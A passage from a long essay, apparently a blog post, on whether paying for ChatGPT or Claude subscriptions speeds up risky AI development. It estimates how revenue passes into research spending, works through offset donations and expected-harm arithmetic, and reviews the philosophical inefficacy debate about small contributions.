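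OpenAI has reserves, so it doesn't have to cancel an experiment this month because a customer has left. But the reserves may only delay the effect of losing her $15. If she had stayed, OpenAI would still have that money in 2028, when it might be hard to replace.

Anthropic has even less immediate need for cash. Mowshowitz notes that by late October it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. Customers have therefore covered most of its costs so far. This doesn't show that Long is wrong, because if customers had paid less, Anthropic could have spent more of its investors' money and done the same research.

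At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including unused credit, and owed suppliers $69.8 billion over the following twelve months, according to Sacra. It could have paid all of that without selling any subscriptions. Its share offering in November brought in about $81 billion more.

Google no longer has more money than it can use. Epoch AI found in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*). Google also planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). An extra dollar from a Gemini subscriber now probably replaces a dollar that Google would have had to raise, whereas it may once have added to Google's cash reserves. This substitution makes little difference to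 research as long as investors will supply the next dollar on similar terms, which they probably will for a company as profitable as Google.

### What revenue tells investors

OpenAI's recent fundraising is the best test of Long's claim that the company can sell stock whenever it likes. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by the start of December, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients were interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

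Long's billion dollars was clearly available, since OpenAI raised $11 billion, but OpenAI couldn't raise $30 billion at the price it wanted. It could presumably have sold more shares at a lower price. Even at half the valuation, selling $20 billion of shares would give new investors only about 3% of the company. But a steep price cut would reduce the value of employees' shares and might put off buyers in the public offering that OpenAI plans for 2027, so it may prefer to raise less.

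This is an example of a positive value of a in the formula, where investors want better terms to supply more money. It doesn't show that OpenAI has cut its research. A company that wanted $30 billion and expects to get $20 billion might delay some projects or just use its reserves faster.

Weak revenue can't explain all of the funding trouble either. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already lowered its funding target by the end of October, when some investors cut their commitments during a fall in AI shares. News that revenue had stalled came out more than a month later.

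Still, investors care about revenue. A $1.25 trillion valuation would be 25 times OpenAI's annualized revenue. MichaelDickens uses the same kind of ratio in his own estimate. If the ratio stayed the same, an extra dollar of annual revenue would add $25 to the valuation. Only a small part of that could reach the research budget. OpenAI is selling shares worth just 1.6% of the valuation, so it could raise about 40 cents more for the same dilution. The other $24.60 would be a paper gain for existing shareholders.

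Even a heavy user who loses OpenAI money can help it here, unless investors find out how much she costs to serve.

The fall in share prices on 4 December suggests that news about OpenAI's revenue can affect other companies. After The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, fell 8%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12%, according to Forlini. If OpenAI buys less computing power than investors had assumed, both companies will sell less. A lower share price also makes it more expensive for CoreWeave to raise money for new data centres.

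However, Forlini attributes part of the fall to turmoil after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before a Senate committee the previous day. Anthropic's shares barely moved, though they should have fallen too if investors had decided that people want less AI in general. Investors may have expected OpenAI's customers to switch to other AI companies, in which case the industry would lose little revenue.

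The shortfall was also very large. If $50 billion in revenue is 20% below expectations, the shortfall is about $12.5 billion, which is what about 52 million people pay in a year for a $20-a-month plan.

### Contracts signed before the customers arrive

AI companies often have to buy computing power before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that buying too much reduces a company's profits, while buying too little loses customers to its rivals. Anthropic bought too little, and by April 2026 its customers faced stricter usage limits and frequent outages, and some businesses had moved to competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026).

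Customers helped to change Anthropic's plans. Parekh, in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, quotes a New York Times report in which Dario Amodei said the company's rapid growth had greatly increased its need for computing power. By November, Anthropic had about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to Sacra. That total includes leases that haven't started and contracts signed after September, which may be why it is higher than the $750 billion Mills reported in October.

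About $447.5 billion of this falls due before 2031, or roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was only about $80 billion at the end of October. Even if it spent all the money it had in September and all it raised in November, it would still need about $220 billion from customers or new investors to meet these commitments. Anthropic has ordered all this for customers it doesn't have yet, and the suppliers have agreed because they expect those customers to come.

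If strong sales convince Anthropic and its suppliers that demand will keep growing, they may agree to a contract worth many times the sales themselves. Much of the new computing power will go to answering customers' questions, but the same chips can also run research, and a company can move them between the two within weeks or months. This makes a large order less risky, because Anthropic can train models on any chips its customers don't need, and can move chips from research to paying customers if it runs short of money.

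The two companies seem to base their spending on current demand to different degrees. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Amodei has accused some competitors of taking too much risk with their spending and said Anthropic was spending somewhat less. OpenAI has told investors that its larger supply of computing power is an advantage. If OpenAI buys computing power well ahead of its sales while Anthropic waits for more evidence of demand, an extra Claude subscription may affect orders more than an extra ChatGPT subscription. But both companies have expanded so fast that I wouldn't put much weight on this.

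People in the industry disagree about whether a lack of money is holding back data centre construction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading companies. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Huang estimates that one gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion.

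Both may be right. The three companies on the panel rent out computing power and have to finance much of the equipment, so they would notice a shortage of money before Anthropic did. But a lender deciding whether to finance a data centre will want to know whether the future tenant can afford the rent. OpenAI's revenue could therefore affect how much its suppliers can build, even while OpenAI has $130 billion.

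### When money can't buy more chips

Suppose factories can make only a million AI chips this year, however much anyone pays. If AI companies spend 10% more on chips, they will get the same million chips at a 10% higher price. The pass-through to spending would be positive, but the amount of research would not increase, so the extra spending would not make future models more dangerous, at least this year.

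The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so supply isn't fixed. But some of the extra spending seems to go into higher prices. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, largely because it had to rent expensive computing power at short notice. Epoch AI estimates that memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Part of that increase may come from chips having more memory, and part from memory makers charging more because they can't keep up with demand.

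A single company can still get more chips in a shortage by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest goes to cloud customers and to other uses inside the large technology companies, so the developers have plenty of others to outbid. If OpenAI outbids a bank, frontier research can grow even if the total number of chips doesn't, but outbidding Anthropic only moves research from one company to the other.

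High chip prices also encourage manufacturers to build more factories. A factory takes years to build, so spending that only raises prices in 2026 may lead to more chips in 2029. The shortage therefore weakens a subscription's effect on the next few models more than its effect on later ones.

### Customers and research compete for compute

When chips are scarce, customers take computing power that researchers could have used. A company that charges a flat $20 has to limit usage at some point, as an expert explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. It can also send easy questions to a smaller model. Both measures leave more chips for research but give customers less.

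Outsiders have only rough figures for how companies divide their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the other half for serving customers. Research had taken a larger share in 2024, so the balance shifted towards customers as ChatGPT grew.

The computing power used for research still grew, because the total supply grew by more than enough to offset research's smaller share. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common unit of AI computing power) at the end of 2024, and about 1.74 million a year later. Even if it had used all 386,000 for research, half of 1.74 million would be more than twice as many. Customers took a larger share of the supply, but their demand had presumably helped to expand it.

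Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this, although they don't separate research from serving customers. Its revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose from $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion, or 47 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Some of that increase paid for serving the new customers, and some of the research would have happened without them, so each extra dollar of revenue probably added well below 47 cents to research spending over that period.

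Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that companies use most of their research compute on work such as experiments, before they begin the final training of a model for release. An experiment is easier to postpone than a training run that has already started. A sudden increase in customers might therefore leave the next release on schedule but give researchers less time to try out ideas for the one after.

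In the short term, a heavy user's subscription could even reduce spending on new models, because her requests take up scarce chips that could otherwise train them. But her demand may also lead the company to order more chips.

### When the pass-through is near zero, moderate or above one

Extra revenue adds almost nothing to spending on new models when a company has already decided what to spend and either has ample cash or can sell shares at a steady price. Anthropic will probably be in this position for most of the coming year. It has far more money than it needs to pay its bills, and it has already ordered much of the computing power it will use. If chips are also scarce, any extra money that does reach research may achieve little.

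Pass-through is likely to be moderate, perhaps 10 to 70 cents per dollar, when each further billion from investors costs noticeably more than the last, or when managers let research grow with sales. The estimates for drug research and for the manufacturers fall in this range. OpenAI seems closer to this position than when Long made his argument, because it has now found a limit to what investors will pay. Because OpenAI has reserves, a payment today might not affect its spending until 2028.

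The pass-through exceeds one only if a dollar of revenue brings in more than a dollar of outside money for research. This is most plausible when investors are unsure whether a company will keep growing, the company is about to raise a large sum, and chip makers can still increase production. OpenAI may meet the first two conditions in 2027, before its public offering.

A company can spend more than it earns without having a pass-through above one. Anthropic's projections for 2025 implied costs of about $9.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures Epoch AI took from The Information. But investors covered the gap, and they might have covered a larger one if there had been fewer customers. Even Anthropic's computing commitments for the years before 2031 come to only about $1.30 a year for each dollar of its current annualized revenue. If half of that computing power went to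 research, the research share would be 65 cents. For the pass-through to exceed one, an extra dollar of revenue would have to affect investors and suppliers more than the average dollar does. That could happen if several billion dollars of new sales changed their view of the whole market, but they wouldn't notice one more subscriber.

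## Estimating the effect of one subscription

If 10 cents of each extra dollar of revenue reaches research, a year of ChatGPT Plus adds $24 to spending on future models. Estimating the resulting harm requires working out what $24 changes in an industry that spends many billions. MichaelDickens attempted this in October 2025 with a short model of how much a subscriber would have to donate to AI safety work to cancel the harm of subscribing.

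In the model, harm is proportional to spending. If a payment causes a billionth of what frontier AI companies spend, it causes a billionth of the harm they do, and donating a billionth of the cost of cancelling all that harm would offset the payment. The size of the donation therefore doesn't depend on how likely AI is to kill everyone, because a higher risk would make the payment more harmful and the donation more useful by the same factor.

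For a payment of $1, with a middle value for each range, the steps are:

1. An extra $1 of revenue raises the company's valuation by about $7. That was a typical ratio for startups in 2025. Anthropic's was 36, but MichaelDickens put the excess down to hopes for future products.
2. AI companies raise 5% to 20% of their valuation from investors and spend it. At 10%, the $7 leads to 70 cents of extra spending.
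3. Frontier AI companies will spend $66 billion in 2026, so 70 cents is about one part in 94 billion.
4. Safety groups spend $30 million to $100 million a year, and 10 to 100 times as much would cancel the harm. That gives a cost between $300 million and $10 billion. One part in 94 billion of a middle value, $1.7 billion, is about 2 cents.

The 2-cent figure is only a hand calculation. MichaelDickens ran the model in Squiggle, a programming language that calculates with ranges of possible values, and got a mean of 87 cents and a median of 6 cents for each dollar paid. For a $20 monthly subscription, the mean is about $17 a month and the median is $1.20.

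The first two steps give a pass-through of 70 cents per dollar, which is at the top of the moderate range in the evidence from other industries. All of it comes through investors, since the estimate leaves out revenue that a company spends directly. The estimate also treats every dollar of spending as equally harmful, whether it pays for training a new model or answering a customer's question.

The $66 billion figure also doesn't match the post's own assumptions. The post lists about $63 billion that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI raised in 2025, then assumes that these companies account for half of the industry's spending and that the money will last 18 months, which gives $84 billion a year. The difference hardly matters compared with the uncertainty in the last step.

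### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Suppose ten answers are equally likely, and nine are 6 cents while the tenth is $8.16. The median is 6 cents and the mean is 87 cents. The model's results have a similar shape, with many small values and a few very large ones.

Values within the post's ranges can't produce a mean of 87 cents if the valuation rises by only $7. Even 20% in the second step and $10 billion in the last give only 21 cents, though with Anthropic's ratio of 36 the result would be $1.09. But Squiggle normally leaves a 10% chance that the true value lies outside a range the user enters, and some runs combine several extreme values. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as is usual when several uncertain numbers are multiplied, the highest 1% account for about half of the mean, and the chance that the true figure is above 87 cents is only about one in eight.

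The mean cost of cancelling the harm exaggerates how much a donor has to give to offset her expected harm, although the mean usually matters more than the median for minimising expected harm, because a small chance of great harm still counts. Suppose it is equally likely that $300 million or $10 billion would cancel the harm. The mean cost is $5.15 billion, but each donated dollar does 33 times as much good if the lower figure is right as it does if the higher one is. The average good per dollar is therefore the same as if the cost were about $580 million, roughly a ninth of the mean. A donor who wants the expected good of her gift to match the expected harm of her payment can give far less than the mean suggests. She would need to give much more to be nearly certain of cancelling the harm.

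### The inputs a year later

OpenAI and Anthropic alone are on course to spend about twice the model's forecast for the whole industry. Anthropic's expenses were $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026), including $17.5 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan. Another quarter like that would bring the year's total to $52 billion. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion on top of $35 billion in revenue (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). That implies spending of roughly $80 billion, up from $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026).

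Google, Meta and other developers don't publish comparable figures for their frontier models. If together they spend nearly as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the total for frontier models is about $250 billion. Epoch AI estimates total capital spending on AI at almost $1 trillion a year, but not all of that is for frontier models.

Companies have recently raised a smaller share of their valuation in each round than the 10% used in the hand calculation. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in the spring, or just under 7%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Its November share offering raised more than $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, or at least 6.7%, by Dina's figures. OpenAI is seeking to raise 1.6% of its valuation. A company can raise money more than once a year, so 5% is a reasonable middle value.

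The figure for safety spending was already much too low when MichaelDickens wrote. The amounts listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's donors, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. More than half of the 2026 total is Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, which also covers other catastrophic risks. But even half of the 2025 total would be almost three times the model's upper figure.

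It is unclear how this correction should change the estimate. If canceling the harm still takes 10 to 100 times current spending, the cost is now $18.5 billion to $185 billion. But more donations presumably didn't make the problem many times harder to solve. If the cost is still the original $300 million to $10 billion, donors may already be spending enough to cancel all the harm from AI companies, which few people who worry about AI would accept.

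| Input | October 2025 | Late 2026 | Basis of the newer figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valuation added by $1 of revenue | $7 | $7 | Assumed |
| Share of valuation raised and spent | 5–20% | 5% | Recent funding rounds, rounded |
| Yearly spending by frontier AI companies | $66 billion | $250 billion | About half from company figures, the rest assumed |
| Cost of cancelling the harm | $0.3–10 billion | $0.3–10 billion or $18.5–185 billion | Assumed |

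With middle values for the newer inputs, the donation needed to cancel the harm is 0.24 cents per dollar of subscription if the original cost estimate is right, and 8 cents if the cost of cancelling the harm has grown with safety spending. For a year of ChatGPT Plus, that is 58 cents or about $20. The answer changes by a factor of more than 30 depending on this cost, which can't be determined from financial reports.

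### An average dollar and an extra dollar

The table keeps the ratio of $7, although investors value OpenAI at about 25 times its annualized revenue. Using 25 would make the donations 3.6 times as large, or about $2 or $70 a year. But 25 is the company's total value divided by its total revenue, which doesn't measure how much the value would rise with one more dollar of revenue.

Suppose investors value OpenAI's present business at $250 billion, or 5 times its revenue, and its chance of one day automating most office work at another $1 trillion. The total valuation is then 25 times revenue. If another subscriber makes the present business slightly bigger but doesn't change investors' estimate of that chance, an extra dollar of revenue adds only $5 to the valuation. The split is invented, but some of the actual valuation must rest on hopes of this kind.

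Anthropic's history also suggests that an extra dollar of revenue adds less to its valuation than the average dollar does. Its valuation was 36 times its revenue in September 2025. In May 2026, its $965 billion valuation was about 21 times its annualized revenue, which Fortune (2026) put at $47 billion. By the November listing, the ratio was about 19. If each new dollar had added $36, the company's $80 billion in annualized revenue would have made it worth $2.9 trillion at the listing, nearly twice its actual valuation. Many other things changed over those months, so these ratios don't measure the effect of an extra dollar.

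Investors also do not value Anthropic and OpenAI in proportion to their sales. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI $10 billion, yet their valuations are close. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "they do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another," Dina reports.

Faster growth could make an extra dollar of revenue worth more than the average dollar, but investors wouldn't notice one subscriber. A high ratio of valuation to revenue also depends on the revenue continuing, so someone who subscribes for a year and then leaves adds less to the valuation than a customer who stays. $7 may therefore be too high for a single subscription.

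### From dollars to seconds

A more direct approach is to estimate, without using valuations, how much sooner future models would arrive because of one subscription. This requires one new number, the responsiveness of progress to spending. A responsiveness of 0.5 means 1% more spending makes progress 0.5% faster.

years of acceleration = (payment × pass-through × responsiveness) ÷ yearly capability spending

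Multiplying the payment by the pass-through gives the extra money for research and training. Dividing that by the yearly total gives the proportional increase in spending, and the responsiveness converts it into a proportional increase in speed. If AI progresses 1% faster for a year, it ends the year 1% of a year further ahead.

As an illustration, take a payment of $240, a pass-through of 0.1, a responsiveness of 0.5 and capability spending of $100 billion a year:

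($240 × 0.1 × 0.5) ÷ $100,000,000,000 = 0.00000000012 years

Paying for a year of ChatGPT Plus would make every later model arrive about 0.004 seconds sooner.

Only the $240 is known. The responsiveness is probably below one, since some of the extra money goes into higher chip prices and developers run the best experiments first, but nobody has measured it well. The $100 billion is also a guess. If OpenAI and Anthropic put half of their spending into future models, their share is about $66 billion, and other developers add an unknown amount. Epoch AI found enough data to break down spending at only three companies, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, and couldn't separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

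More extreme assumptions change the result a lot. With a pass-through of 0.01, a responsiveness of 0.3 and capability spending of $250 billion, the acceleration is less than a ten-thousandth of a second. With a pass-through of 1.5, a responsiveness of 1 and spending of $60 billion, it is almost a fifth of a second. If Brendan Long is right that the pass-through is zero, there is no acceleration.

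The same payment also has a smaller effect each year as the industry grows. OpenAI's spending more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. If the rest of the industry's capability spending grew as fast, $240 paid in 2025 brought future models forward by more than twice as much as $240 paid in 2026 does.

### From seconds to lives

Four thousandths of a second sounds too short to matter, but it would affect everyone alive. Consider someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%, and who thinks ten more years of preparation would remove that risk at a steady rate. On this view, each year of acceleration raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The expected number of deaths from one subscription is then

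0.00000000012 years × 0.01 per year × 8,000,000,000 people = about 0.01

There would then be one expected death for about every hundred people who subscribe for a year, or for every $25,000 they pay in total. Most people would consider that a lot of harm in return for help with drafting reports. The result depends on the less extreme assumptions behind the 0.004-second estimate. The highest estimate of the acceleration would give almost half a death per subscriber, and the lowest about 0.0002.

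The 0.01 is a number of expected deaths, so nobody could identify a particular person who died. In almost every possible future, those four milliseconds change nothing. But there is a tiny chance that they determine whether some piece of safety work is finished in time, and multiplying that chance by the world's population gives 0.01. Whether a person should act on such a number is a separate ethical question.

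The calculation counts only people alive now. The figure would be vastly larger if it also included the generations that extinction would prevent.

### Earlier medicine

Faster AI might also save lives, by bringing forward treatments for cancer, heart disease or ageing. A calculation that includes the deaths from acceleration but leaves out these lives is biased against paying. If a year's acceleration brings the treatments forward by a year, the full estimate is

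net lives saved = years of acceleration × (lives saved by a year's earlier medicine − added extinction risk per year × 8 billion)

About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually made it possible to prevent a tenth of those deaths, reaching that point a year sooner would save 6 million people. One percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, so the acceleration would still do far more harm than good. The table shows the net result for one $240 subscription, using the illustrative 0.004 seconds. A minus sign means expected deaths.

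| Extinction risk added by a year's acceleration | Earlier medicine saves 1 million | Saves 6 million | Saves 30 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 percentage points | +0.00002 | +0.0006 | +0.0035 |
| 0.1 percentage points | −0.0008 | −0.0002 | +0.0026 |
| 1 percentage point | −0.0095 | −0.0089 | −0.0060 |

If earlier medicine saves 6 million people, the two effects balance when a year's acceleration adds 0.075 percentage points of risk. Even if AI could prevent every death in the world, they would balance at 0.75 points. People who count lives equally and think a year's acceleration adds a full point should therefore want progress to slow down, however good the medicine is.

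The pass-through determines how much a subscription accelerates AI, while the terms in the brackets determine whether that acceleration is good or bad. Long and MichaelDickens could therefore settle their disagreement about company budgets and still not know whether a payment reduces or increases deaths.

Several other assumptions can change the sign. Drug trials take years, so speeding up AI by a year may bring treatments forward by only a few months. Most people who die of disease are old, while extinction would also kill children, so counting years of life instead of lives makes the medical benefit smaller relative to the extinction risk, unless the treatments add decades. If future generations count, even a very small added risk outweighs the medical benefit. But faster AI might help prevent a pandemic or another disaster that could kill everyone. If that effect is large enough, acceleration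 lowers the total risk of extinction, and both terms favour paying.

The choice of company could also matter. MichaelDickens expects that speeding up Anthropic is bad, but says he isn't confident. He considers Anthropic the least unsafe of the AI companies, so he thinks money that speeds it up might improve humanity's chances.

### Donating to cancel the harm

Offsetting a harm means donating to work that reduces it, to cancel one's own contribution. With AI risk, the donation could help the same people that the subscription payment endangers, since extinction would kill everyone. This avoids the common objection that helping one person doesn't make up for harming another.

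MichaelDickens subscribes to Claude. He had given a lot of money to AI safety the year before, but none of it specifically as an offset. After building the model, he decided to donate an extra $240 a year, or $1 for every $1 he spends on the subscription. He rounded up from 87 cents because the model isn't precise. He remained undecided whether offsetting makes moral sense, and wondered if there is a rule against causing harm even when one makes up for it.

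Others have suggested much smaller amounts. Watts proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that a safety organisation could sell access to an open model, so that subscribers' money would go to work they approved of. A commenter replied that people shouldn't worry about the $20 a month, and that $10 a year to the Long-Term Future Fund "would more than suffice" as an offset. When asked about the ratio, the commenter admitted to not having thought about it, but sketched a way to work it out by treating the payment as if the company had found the money on the ground, and assuming that a 1% rise in safety spending cancels a 1% rise in capability spending.

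With $1.85 billion of safety giving and $100 billion of capability spending, this method gives 1.85 cents per dollar, or about $4 a year for one subscription. Counting AI companies' spending on their own safety teams would raise the figure.

| Method | Yearly donation for a $240 subscription |
| --- | --- |
| MichaelDickens's own practice | $240 |
| His model's mean | $209 |
| His model's median | $14 |
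| Newer inputs, cost grows with safety spending | $20 |
| Newer inputs, original cost | $0.58 |
| The commenter's guess | $10 |
| The commenter's method with 2026 figures | $4 |

Most of these amounts are small compared with the price of the subscription. If the woman with the upgrade offer would gain even an hour a month from ChatGPT Plus, a $20 donation once a year is unlikely to change her decision. But at MichaelDickens's mean, the real price of the subscription is just over $37 a month, which might change it.

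All the methods except the commenter's guess and MichaelDickens's round number assume that donations can buy safety at a steady rate. The commenter who objected to Jeffrey Ladish's donations in 2023 doubted this, because the field seemed to lack ideas and talent more than money. If a research group has the funds to hire but can't find anyone suitable, another $240 will go unspent, while OpenAI spends its share of the subscription on chips.

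The field's largest funder seems to agree in part. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving advertised for people to start new AI safety organisations, offering between $200,000 and more than $200 million for each, according to Manifund. It is evidently short of founders. But small projects can still go unfunded. One funding round that closed in July gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing.

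Money can also bring people into the field. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, offers grants of up to $200,000 to those who want to switch careers. Recipients need time to become useful, so money given in 2026 may not produce good research until 2028 or later, while AI companies can spend money on chips much sooner.

A subscriber with $240 can't use most of the channels in Manifund's guide. Coefficient Giving looks for donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy advises those who give at least $1 million. Manifund lets anyone donate to individual projects. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, but its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts donations.

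An offset only works if she gives money that she wouldn't have donated otherwise. If she already gives $1,000 a year to AI safety and relabels $20 of it as an offset for ChatGPT, the subscription does as much harm as before. Some effective altruists conclude from this that she should decide how much to give and then give all of it wherever it does the most good. On this view, a malaria charity that saves more lives per dollar would be a better choice than an offset, even though it does nothing about the risk she helped to pay for.

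## Whether a contribution too small to notice can be wrong

The illustrative effect of a year's subscription is four thousandths of a second, which is too short for anyone to notice. The woman with the upgrade offer might conclude that paying can't be wrong, but tens of millions of other subscribers could say the same, and their payments together might well bring dangerous models closer. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem, and they have mostly debated it using the example of buying chicken at a supermarket.

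Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a shopper deciding whether to buy a chicken. If several hundred thousand people stopped buying chicken this week, the industry would raise far fewer birds, but the shop seems to order the same number whether or not this shopper buys one. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, object to buying chicken because of what happens when everyone does it, yet their theory seems to allow each purchase. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, points out that other moral theories have this problem too, because most give some weight to an act's effects on welfare.

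### One purchase in a thousand

Suppose a supplier orders another 1,000 units each time customers have bought 1,000. Out of every 1,000 purchases, 999 change nothing and one triggers the whole order. A customer who doesn't know how close the next order is has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering it, so on average her purchase causes

1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 extra unit

The expected effect of one buyer's purchase is the same as if the supplier replaced every unit as it sold. The size of the supplier's order doesn't matter, because an order ten times as large is one-tenth as likely to depend on that purchase.

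Peter Singer argued this way about vegetarians in 1980, and Kagan and Alastair Norcross later defended versions of the argument. In an example of Norcross's that Budolfson quotes, the chicken industry reacts only when 10,000 people give up chicken, by raising 250,000 fewer birds a year. One person who gives it up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, so on average she spares 25 a year, the number she used to eat.

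Kagan shows that whether a customer's purchase makes a difference depends on the total number of sales, not on whether she is the one who triggers the order. Suppose the butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. If 67 people buy one each, he orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home, including the 50th. If exactly 50 people buy one, any of them could have prevented the second crate by staying at home. A shopper who can't predict the total has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group where one fewer purchase would have changed the order.

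One LessWrong commenter applied reasoning with the same structure as Norcross's to ChatGPT Plus. The commenter wondered whether $60 a quarter might make OpenAI's revenue round up to a more impressive figure, leading somebody there to work slightly harder on capabilities. If OpenAI rounded to the nearest $100 million, $60 would have about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of changing the figure. Nobody knows whether the higher figure would make anyone work harder.

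### Very small chances

Her subscription will almost certainly change nothing that matters, but that isn't enough to justify it. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) describes rescuers who must save miners from floodwater without knowing which of two shafts the miners are in. Closing the first gate saves ten men if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine men either way. The rescuers should close the third gate, although one of the other two would certainly save more. They have to weigh each possible result by its probability, and a subscriber has to do the same with the unlikely results of paying.

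Norcross, in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, argues that a chance that sounds negligible may not be if the harm is large enough. He recalls a physicist who told a television interviewer not to worry about a new particle collider, because the chance that it would destroy the planet was no more than about one in ten million. With seven billion people alive, that would be 700 expected deaths. Others later assured Norcross that the physicist's figure was far too high, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure.

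The chance that one subscription tips the world into extinction is far smaller still, about 1 in 800 billion on the illustrative figures behind the four thousandths of a second. Many people would round that down to zero, as they do with the far larger risk of crossing a road. Rounding down is reasonable for a risk that one person takes once, but it works badly as a rule for everyone. If 50 million subscribers each ignore a chance of 1 in 800 billion, together they ignore a chance of about 1 in 16,000, which no sensible government would accept for the sake of better chatbots.

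A better reason for doubt is that nobody can estimate such a chance reliably, because any estimate comes from multiplying several guesses. A subscriber therefore has good grounds for treating the chance as very uncertain, but not for treating it as zero.

### Budolfson's T-shirts

Budolfson thinks the threshold argument fails even if the arithmetic is right, because customers usually know enough to tell that one more purchase is unlikely to reach a threshold. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest cheaply and burns them in a stove. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000, but he never has.

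Crossing the threshold here would add 5,000 shirts. Each purchase would cause one extra shirt on average only if the customer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing it. Anyone who knows Richard's sales history can see that the real chance is much lower, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

Kagan accepts that special information can make a purchase harmless. If a shopper got a phone call proving that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken today, she could buy the 67th without affecting the order. Kagan thinks shoppers almost never have such information. Budolfson thinks they are usually in much the same position without the call, because they know that supply chains contain slack. Shops send out-of-date meat to dog food plants. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, and hardly react to a price change of one cent. If each stage absorbs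 small changes from the stage before, a single purchase has almost no chance of affecting the farm.

### Why slack may not help

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, begin their reply with the combined effect of many purchases. Agricultural economists have estimated that if people bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The figure is below a million because the extra demand raises prices, which leads some other customers to buy less. The effects of the million purchases have to add up to 760,000, so if the first purchase had almost no expected effect, some later ones would need to have a larger effect. But a million extra chickens spread across the United States in a week is fewer than three per supermarket, and it would be strange if the third mattered enormously more than the first.

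Their other argument allows for big jumps in production with long flat stretches between them. A shopper doesn't know where on this curve the country's total will fall, so her expected effect is an average over all the places it might be. In their example, she expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens this year and is 95% sure that the figure is within about 20 million of that. Her purchase then increases production by at least 0.68 of a chicken on average. This argument fails for Richard's customers only because they can predict his sales precisely enough to know that he won't reach 18,000.

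Waste doesn't necessarily stop a single purchase from affecting production either. Isaacs and colleagues compare a shop that orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell with one that always orders a thousand more and throws away the surplus. The second shop wastes more, but an extra sale raises its next order by just as much. If noise in the supply chain blocked nine out of ten signals from shops to farms, it would weaken the effect of a million purchases by the same factor as the effect of one. Farmers do respond to a million purchases, so the noise can't be blocking nearly all the signals.

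The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) uses the buffers to argue against the people who appeal to them. Suppose a buffer is so large that one person has no reason to change. If the whole group is also unlikely to exceed it, the group has no reason to change either, so what each person should do doesn't conflict with what they should all do.

Norcross adds that the average doesn't have to be exact. Even if slack cut the expected effect to a twentieth of a chicken, that would still be just over two days of a factory-farmed bird's six-week life, in exchange for one person's enjoyment of a meal.

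Budolfson is right that nobody can prove by reasoning alone that one purchase has the average effect, and Isaacs and colleagues agree. But their argument about chickens is stronger than his, because they have evidence of how farmers respond to large changes in demand. For AI, the corresponding evidence would be the pass-through, and the estimates of it are much weaker.

### Where a subscription fits

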